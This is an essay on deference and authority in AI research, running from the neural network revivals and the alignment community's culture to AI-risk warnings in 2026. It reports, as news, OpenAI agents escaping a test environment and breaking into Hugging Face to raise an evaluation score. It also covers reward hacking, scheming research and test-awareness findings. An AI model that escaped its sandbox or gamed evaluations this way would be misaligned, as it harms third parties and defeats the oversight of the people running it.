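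### The first revival

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, was the training method that finally caught on. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. After the network processes an example, the program measures the error, works backwards through the layers using calculus to find how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A network trained this way can learn exclusive-or, including the weights of the hidden unit.

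Researchers returned to neural networks quickly. A meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in 1987 had 1,500. At a meeting in 1986, nobody recognised Widrow until a speaker mentioned his work from 1963 and he raised his hand. The Nobel laureates Francis Crick, Leon Cooper and Gerald Edelman all took up the subject, and their prestige now helped it. Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with new criticisms, including of backpropagation, but this time the field kept growing. Funders were more cautious than researchers. A study for ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million for 28 months.

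Enthusiasm for neural networks faded again in the 1990s, when many machine learning researchers preferred methods with tidier mathematics, such as support vector machines, which often did as well or better on the small data sets of the time. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio kept working on neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme on neural computation that Hinton led and the other two joined. The sums were small, but they helped a minority of researchers to meet, train students and keep testing an unpopular idea, much as Rosenstock and colleagues recommend for communities at risk of giving up too early.

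### The 2012 result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest for programs that label new photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 17.0 percent of the 2010 test photographs. In the 2012 contest, a version of the network had an error rate of 15.3 percent on the same measure, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

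In *La revanche des neurones* (2018), the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières report a French computer vision researcher's account of the reaction at that October's conference. Leading figures in the packed room objected that the method would fail on other tasks. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether the network was fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied that it was exactly the same. The researcher thought the result had wrecked ten years of sophisticated work by people who hand-designed the features a program should look for. This account is one person's colourful recollection, given more than five years later.

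Researchers converted quickly, and the vast majority of entries to the following year's contest used deep neural networks. Google bought the start-up that Hinton had founded with his two students, and Facebook hired LeCun, as Thorpe (2019) recounts in a lecture. Thorpe credits the change to graphics chips and large amounts of labelled data. If LeCun was right that the network was of an old kind, then the lack of chips and data explains much of the second slump, and prejudice explains less of it than the story of the persecuted pioneers implies.

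### What the citations show

*Neurons spike back*, the English version of the study by Cardon and colleagues, uses citations to trace the rivalry over a longer period. The researchers searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for terms typical of each approach. They found 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, and compared their influence from 1935 to 2005. Symbolic work led from the early 1960s, and neural networks did not clearly regain the lead until the mid-1990s. A map of the 100 authors cited most often in papers that mention artificial intelligence splits into two clusters, with Minsky in one and Hinton and LeCun in the other.

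Symbolic AI had therefore lost its lead in the literature well before 2012. The ImageNet result that year mostly embarrassed a different group, computer vision specialists, many of whom already used other kinds of machine learning. The popular story treats the two groups as one, although they lost their authority about twenty years apart.

The totals depend heavily on the search terms. "Artificial neural network" also matches papers by engineers who used the technique as a tool and had no part in the controversy, and neither list includes support vector machines, the main competitor around 2000. Cardon and colleagues collected the publications in 2018, so the timeline partly reflects the tastes of people writing after deep learning had prevailed. A citation also doesn't show whether an author deferred to Minsky, learned from him or thought he was wrong.

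### Lessons for AI risk

This history shows that a confident establishment can be wrong for decades, but that is weak support for any particular dissenter. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new ideas in a field are good, and that its leaders reject 3 of the 10 good ones and 81 of the 90 bad ones. Although these leaders make serious mistakes, only 3 of the 84 ideas they reject, or about 4 percent, are good. Neural networks are famous because they were one of the exceptions. The lesson can also be used against either side of the debate over AI risk. Ten years ago it counted against machine learning researchers who dismissed existential risk, and now critics can use it against the laureates and company heads who warn of it.

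The other common lesson is that a clear demonstration can overturn authority quickly, whereas Planck thought a new idea had to wait for its opponents to die. Minsky and Papert both lived until 2016, long enough to see deep learning win. Rosenblatt, the leading dissenter, had died early. But the ImageNet result persuaded people because they had accepted the test beforehand and the photographs had known labels. Some claims about AI risk can be tested this way, such as whether a given model will deceive its developers under set conditions, but the central claim about existential risk cannot.

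The reception of *Perceptrons* suggests that people should distinguish what eminent researchers have shown from what they suspect. Minsky and Papert described their judgement about larger networks as intuition, but readers repeated it without that qualification. The same can happen when Hinton gives a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe and others cite it as a finding by one of the inventors of deep learning.

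Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were once outsiders who worked on neural networks for years while the approach was unpopular, and they are now authorities. People who share Hinton's and Bengio's fears about AI can cite that record in support of their view, but so can people who share LeCun's calm.

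## How authority works inside the alignment community

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun became authorities by building something that worked. The founders of AI alignment could not earn authority that way, because the powerful systems they worried about did not exist yet. They earned it mostly by writing, and some of their readers went on to form the alignment community.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to build AGI himself. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. He opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to Transformer's *The perils of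 AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction led them to join the field. Most academics stayed away, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Christiano came later and was closer to mainstream machine learning. He worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group METR began.

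### One community, according to its observers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) is a qualitative study by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues of how this community sustains itself. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.

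Ahmed and colleagues describe recruitment and research as reinforcing each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student realises that one community has guided all these choices and increasingly influences companies and governments too. If such careers are common, a newcomer's teachers, employers and favourite writers may all have learned from the same few people, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right.

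The study appeared in a special issue that was openly critical of the AI industry. A passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* blames "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" for limiting what computer scientists can publish. That standpoint doesn't make the study's description wrong, but the lack of a comparison weakens it. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Most academic fields also recruit students, train them and pass papers among friends, so it is hard to tell whether the alignment community is unusually closed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the culture the study describes with driving much of today's research and policymaking, which a description of four activities cannot establish.

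### How members earn standing

The forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, serve some of the functions of academic journals. Readers vote on posts and comments, and on LessWrong a vote counts for more if the voter has received many votes, which creates a mild Matthew effect. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. But anyone can start posting on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky became prominent without the usual credentials.

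Some researchers publish only on the forums. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected their reasons in 2023, and one was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others find conferences too slow. As a result, fewer people outside their circle get a chance to find mistakes in their work.

Established members also choose whom to train and hire. MATS, the best-known mentoring programme, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Preferring people they know could keep outsiders away even though nobody described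 here wants that, as may have happened in the close-knit subfields of biology that Azoulay and colleagues studied.

Forecasters can earn standing through a record that strangers can check. Peter Wildeford came first of 2,975 people in a forecasting contest, and *Open Thread 419* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with the community, gave the result as a reason to rely on his geopolitical opinions. He regularly finishes near the top, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the contest covers questions that can be settled within about a year, and skill at those may not carry over to predicting existential risk.

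### Research agendas and their champions

New researchers often work on whatever the people they admire are working on. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post, traces the field's agendas through 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026 and yearly counts of preprints matching chosen search terms. The event counts partly reflect how thoroughly the compiler searched each period, so the dates are more reliable than the counts.

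MIRI's agenda came first. In 2013 the institute turned from public outreach to mathematics, hoping to understand an ideal reasoner before anyone built a real one. For example, its researchers asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. This work became known as agent foundations, and Yudkowsky was its most prominent champion. It lost support around 2020, once it was clear that powerful AI would probably come from large neural networks, which the theory did little to explain. In 2024 MIRI officially moved from technical research to communications and policy. Nobody had solved the original problems, but the agenda had depended heavily on MIRI and faded when MIRI changed its mind.

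"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) took a different approach. Its six authors, as *AI Alignment* (2023) lists them, were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They translated worries about accidents into five problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on, with a cleaning robot as their main example:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it is in the way.
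- Reward hacking: it covers up a mess so that it can no longer see any dirt.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check everything it does.
- Safe exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Training from human feedback grew out of this work. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and their co-authors published a method in which people watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to produce the behaviour that the second model predicts people will prefer. OpenAI and later its competitors used the method to turn language models into helpful assistants. Most engineers who adopted it did not need to defer to Christiano about AI risk, because they could see that the method improved their products.

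Olah is closely associated with interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. He and his colleagues published "Circuits" in March 2020, and he continued the work at Anthropic, which he co-founded. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the most detailed kind, "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

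The preprint counts in *A genealogy of AI safety* allow a rough check on Hendrycks:

| Year | Human feedback and related methods | Mechanistic interpretability and related methods | All AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

Between 2021 and 2025, the number of interpretability papers grew about 9.5-fold and the number of AI safety papers as a whole grew about 11-fold, though these counts depend on the search terms. Anthropic's leaders may have drawn people into interpretability and helped it keep pace with the rest of the field, but they did not make it grow faster than the field as a whole.

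Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work in late 2025, but in May 2026 Anthropic published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Results like these give researchers a reason to take up interpretability that is independent of Olah's standing.

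### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could hope only to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought readers were giving this opinion too much weight because of who held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the danger for longer than anyone else, but argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had studied the subject at length.

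Garfinkel based this on Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that a few people would write after a deep insight and that would soon improve itself beyond anyone's control. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better.

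Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked", and a selection of someone's worst forecasts can't show how good the rest were. He later conceded that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion, and said he might drop one of his other examples. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

He also stood by a more general argument that the first person to take an idea seriously may be unusually confident rather than unusually good at weighing evidence. People who doubted the idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds. By that reasoning, Hinton and Bengio may be better guides to the size of the risk than Yudkowsky, who identified it long before they did.

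Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Many people have no embarrassing predictions only because they never made bold ones. Ngo thought deference was most useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had excelled at finding such ideas. Effective altruists had also moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which Ngo counted in Yudkowsky's favour. That argument is partly circular, since they might have moved because they deferred to him.

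Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that exact probabilities matter to people who must decide what to work on. If AI is 99.99 percent likely to kill everyone, which is roughly what he took Yudkowsky to believe, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in at most one case in 10,000. If that probability is below 50 percent, the same work keeps more than half its value.

Ngo's answer was to correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence before using them. Imagine that Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the claims behind a research programme and that everyone else gives them 10 percent. A donor might halve his figure to 45 percent and give it 30 percent of the weight:

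0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The programme then looks about twice as promising as it does to everyone else, instead of nine times. But the donor still needs to know how overconfident Yudkowsky is, and neither Garfinkel nor Ngo provided the fair sample of his predictions that would be needed to show that.

### Where members get their opinions

Garfinkel worried most about newcomers, who know the famous names but not the range of opinion in the community. He pointed out that "Death with Dignity" caused a stir although it contained no significant new arguments, and he doubted that the same post by someone else would have had nearly as much impact. This suggests that reputation drew attention to the post, but it doesn't show that the post changed anyone's opinion.

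Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected something similar about timelines, the community's word for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Members seemed to treat each other's dates as independent opinions when all of them might go back to "the same (e.g.) ten people". One reader commented on the post that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he traced the belief, he found that they held it because clever people they knew had said so, and those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis. The milestone came about a year later, so deference had given them the right answer, but their agreement was no more evidence than one person's opinion.

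Another commenter thought people often defer without noticing. They hear a date with some technical reasons and believe the reasons persuaded them, when they mainly trust the speaker. They may also never hear the counterarguments.

Clarke then asked forum users whom they deferred to on timelines, and 91 answered in October 2022. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, well ahead of the rest. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar arguments, so Clarke also counted them as one group.

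The results fit his suspicion that a few people supply most of the forecasts. But the respondents were volunteers, and because forum users admire people who think for themselves, some may have claimed more independence than they had. The survey also recorded whom people deferred to but not how much, so it can't be used to calculate the correlation between their errors.

Newcomers who defer to "the community" may also misread it. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). Respondents generally thought that alignment work was compatible with work on making AI more capable, but expected their colleagues to disagree. A newcomer who adopted the supposed consensus would therefore have held a minority view among respondents.

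### How uniform the community is

Critics accuse the community of groupthink. Transformer, whose main funder is a leading donor to AI safety, quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with studies of ape language fifty years ago. They note that a small, overlapping group of authors, many of whom expect AGI soon, wrote most of the papers, and that worried people may be too quick to see rogue behaviour. *What just happened?*, a harsh insider critique, attacks alignment's "current failed paradigm" and argues that the desire to stay within networks of power and money often keeps researchers from considering alternatives.

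Leading members of the alignment community disagree publicly about most of what matters to them. In 2022, Yudkowsky thought extinction was virtually certain, while Garfinkel put existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. That June, Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list of reasons for despair with a list of his own agreements and disagreements. Many researchers have also given up Yudkowsky's early view that AI would leap from modest ability to superintelligence almost at once, although others still hold it. These disagreements show that the community does not simply obey its founder. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive also leave room for disagreement. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80 percent range ran from 2027 to 2195, which is wide enough to include almost any colleague's forecast.

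*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who were asked to give their own views without deferring to others. They disagreed with one another and with standard views more than the interviewer had expected. But a reader of a LessWrong post on the same interviews, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, objected that most of the 17 worked for AI labs, Open Philanthropy or its close allies. A wider sample might have disagreed even more.

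Despite these quarrels, members could still share a mistake. Nearly everyone in the community believes that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to deserve serious work, and people who think the chance negligible rarely join, so members would agree on this point even if none had ever deferred to another. One commenter on Clarke's post also described what he called "anti-deference", in which members dismiss outside sceptics such as Gary Marcus and may even become surer of their own view because those sceptics reject it.

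Prominent members can also influence which dangers get discussed. In a dispute over *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), a critic complained that widely read memos by high-status people had promoted one of the risks the survey asked about. An organiser doubted that the memos had swayed respondents much.

### A proposal to rely on checks instead of reputations

If members judge research partly by whether they trust its authors, one remedy is to make the work easier for strangers to check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a code for this in July 2026. Its eight principles cover openness, full reporting, claims that match the evidence, independent verification, care of data and models, organised attempts to break results, records of uncertainty, and clear statements of what a finding means for decisions. The requirements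 become stricter as more depends on the claim:

| Type of claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Early ideas | Label conjectures, record uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Findings used to steer research | Publish a plan of analysis, report failures and provide what others need to repeat the work |
| Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Add independent replication or a hostile test by outsiders, and an audit of uncertainties |
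| Claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy | Follow all eight principles |

Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a named committee would have to approve the decision, record it publicly and set a date or condition for reviewing it. Researchers would also have to disclose any access to models or computing power that someone repeating the work would lack. At present, readers often have to take the word of researchers at frontier labs because nobody outside those labs can run the same experiment.

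Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. Navaie was the only scorer, and with so few papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

The code would not affect the opinions that spread most easily, such as a famous person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because those are rarely research findings. Independent checkers may also be hard to find in a field this close-knit, since even teams with no formal connection can share mentors, donors and expectations.

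The requirements are also uneven. A claim that a method makes AI safer needs outside verification from the start, whereas a claim that models scheme against their developers needs it only once someone uses the claim to justify a release or a policy. Navaie defends strictness about safety claims by arguing that a false sense of security could be disastrous. But the critics who drew the comparison with ape language were worried about exaggerated evidence of danger, and the code would let such evidence guide research for years before anyone outside had to test it.

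## Public warnings by eminent researchers and what followed them

Most people hear about existential risk from AI when somebody well known warns of it in an interview or an open letter, not from the alignment community's forums or papers. Such warnings have come every year since 2023. The one that drew the largest response came in September 2026 and began with a researcher hardly anyone outside the labs had heard of.

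### What a signature adds

Open letters rarely contain new evidence, so readers mainly learn who supports the claims. Some defer to the signatories, and others read an argument they would have skipped without Geoffrey Hinton's name on it.

Signatures also affect people who are already worried. The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023 partly to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, according to the statement's introduction. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who fears extinction may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and a list of respected names makes it safer to speak.

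Suppose ten researchers are all worried. One will speak out alone, another will speak once one colleague has, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the boldest decides to wait for one colleague, nobody speaks, although all ten are as worried as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains of this kind in 1978. They can look like information cascades, in which people ignore what they know and follow others. The researchers' agreement is better evidence than agreement in a cascade because each of them reveals what they already believed.

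### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Bengio signed it, and Mila, the institute he founded, announced this in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign. The labs continued training models after the letter was published.

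In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) investigated why people had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. The two MIT students emailed 143 early signers, received 37 replies and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read all of it. Those who responded had signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention, and one hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be careful.

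People with reservations may have been more likely to reply, so the proportions are unreliable, but the replies show that people can sign a long letter without agreeing with all of it. The number of signatures is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 within two months, but the Future of Life Institute itself counts 31,810.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told The New York Times he had believed general AI to be decades away and was now shortening that estimate, and that he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, telling a US Senate subcommittee that July that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could be a few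 years or decades away.

Both men were revising their forecasts of how soon machines would match people, a question closer to their expertise than whether people will keep control of the machines. By Garfinkel's argument about late converts, their change of mind also counts for more than another warning from Yudkowsky would have. It counts for less than two independent opinions, though, because both men were looking at the same language models.

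The Center for AI Safety avoided Vardi's problem by limiting its statement to one sentence. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

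The sentence gives no probability and proposes no policy, which made it easy to sign but also easy to exaggerate. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that top scientists warn of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had compared how much attention the two dangers deserve, not how large they are. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign the sentence without believing the headline.

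### The statements of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio are among the signatories, who now number more than 134,000. If governments adopted such a ban, scientists' opinions would help decide when it ended. A few trusted figures could then produce or block the required consensus by persuading the colleagues who defer to them, so it would matter a great deal whether scientists had formed their opinions independently.

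*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) was signed by people who worked for the companies they wanted to restrain. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, since no company or country wanted to slow down alone. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge".

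*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signers at first and 1,386 by September. Amodei, Olah and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the first, and by September the list also included Legg and Sutskever, who warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". These signers could see for themselves how much AI research their models were doing, so they had less need to defer to others than most signers of earlier letters. But many of them had watched the same models in the same offices, so their judgments may not have been independent. The statement's website initially shows only twenty names, mostly those of executives and well-known scientists.

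### What happened in September 2026

The labs were already uneasy that month. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused some of its training in response. Altman later said the company "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

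OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 8 September the company announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the week.

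Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that same day. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed that claim within 90 minutes. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Staff at other labs joined in. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts, including one by Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Turner wrote that preventing such a disaster had been "literally my day job". On 9 September Hinton told the BBC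 that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk of extinction.

Christiano also supported the warning, and his support was probably more informative than Hinton's, because Hinton's views were already well known. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. That overstates his optimism in 2023, when he thought it almost as likely as not that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future. He now added that a catastrophic loss of control might come "in the very near term". He announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit arm, where, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on the committee that oversees safety across the company.

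Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because that industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In July he had called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense".

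Amodei published the essay calling for slower progress at 10 a.m. in New York on Saturday 12 September, and other lab heads supported it that day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Musk had been one of the best-known signers of the 2023 pause letter, contrary to Berkowitz's claim that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

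Not everyone in the industry agreed. By 16 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### What Coxon's warning owed to eminent people

The speaker's standing did not determine how far these warnings travelled. Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Jan Leike, who helped invent training from human feedback, was much better known when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, but his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

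Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. When Hinton left Google, few people had a grievance against the AI industry. In February and March 2026, American opinion turned against the data centres the industry was building, and by September more than 70 percent opposed having one nearby. The break-in at Hugging Face had also given people an example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

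He adds a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. An algorithm or a few large accounts may have promoted Coxon's post until it began to spread by itself. If so, its reach is not evidence that his warning was better founded than Leike's.

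Senior people matter more to the credibility of the warning. Coxon offered little that readers could check. The journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that he gave no proof of specific negligence, and the reporter Ian Krietzberg pointed out that he had revealed nothing secret about either company. Readers who wanted to know whether the people building AI really feared it had to rely on someone in a position to know, such as Hubinger. His reply drew 40.2 million views in its first two days, more than the 24.1 million for the Coxon post it endorsed, though fewer than Coxon's opening post. Forlini, who found Coxon's message too vague, thought Hubinger's quick agreement underscored its gravity.

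Granovetter's chain fits these events well. Coxon wrote that senior researchers softened their language in public, and another Anthropic employee, Anna Wang, said the fear was common among her peers. If they were right, Coxon, by speaking first, made it easier for people with more standing to say what they already thought, but did not change what his colleagues believed. This account would be wrong if the people who replied had become worried only that week, but several of them had been working on the problem for years.

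Coxon does not seem to have changed the minds of the heads of the labs either. In June, Anthropic had called for the option of a slowdown, and in July, Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei cited both the speed of progress and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for his essay. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Coxon may still have influenced when Amodei published and how many people took notice.

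### Whether warnings change people's minds

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising some counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them anonymously answered the same questions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) compared their answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

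For the main question, people picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. But 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose less than the median, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

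| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved because the arguments were new to them, or because they could not judge the arguments and trusted the speaker. The table is consistent with both explanations. The result for experts is less certain than it appears. If each of the ten had been as likely to go up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would still have been an 8 percent chance that none of them did. They also classified themselves as experts, and did so after the talk.

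The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, which had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they felt the occasion called for it. The audience was also unusual because it had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already worried. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was ten times the 5 percent AI researchers gave when asked a similar question in 2023. An attendee who deferred to AI researchers as a group should therefore have lowered their estimate, while one who deferred to Soares should have raised it. To predict which way a warning will move people who defer to experts, we need to know which experts they have in mind.

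A larger study in 2023 used ordinary journalism. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, recruited 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, and answered again. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. The study had no comparison group and did not track how long the change lasted.

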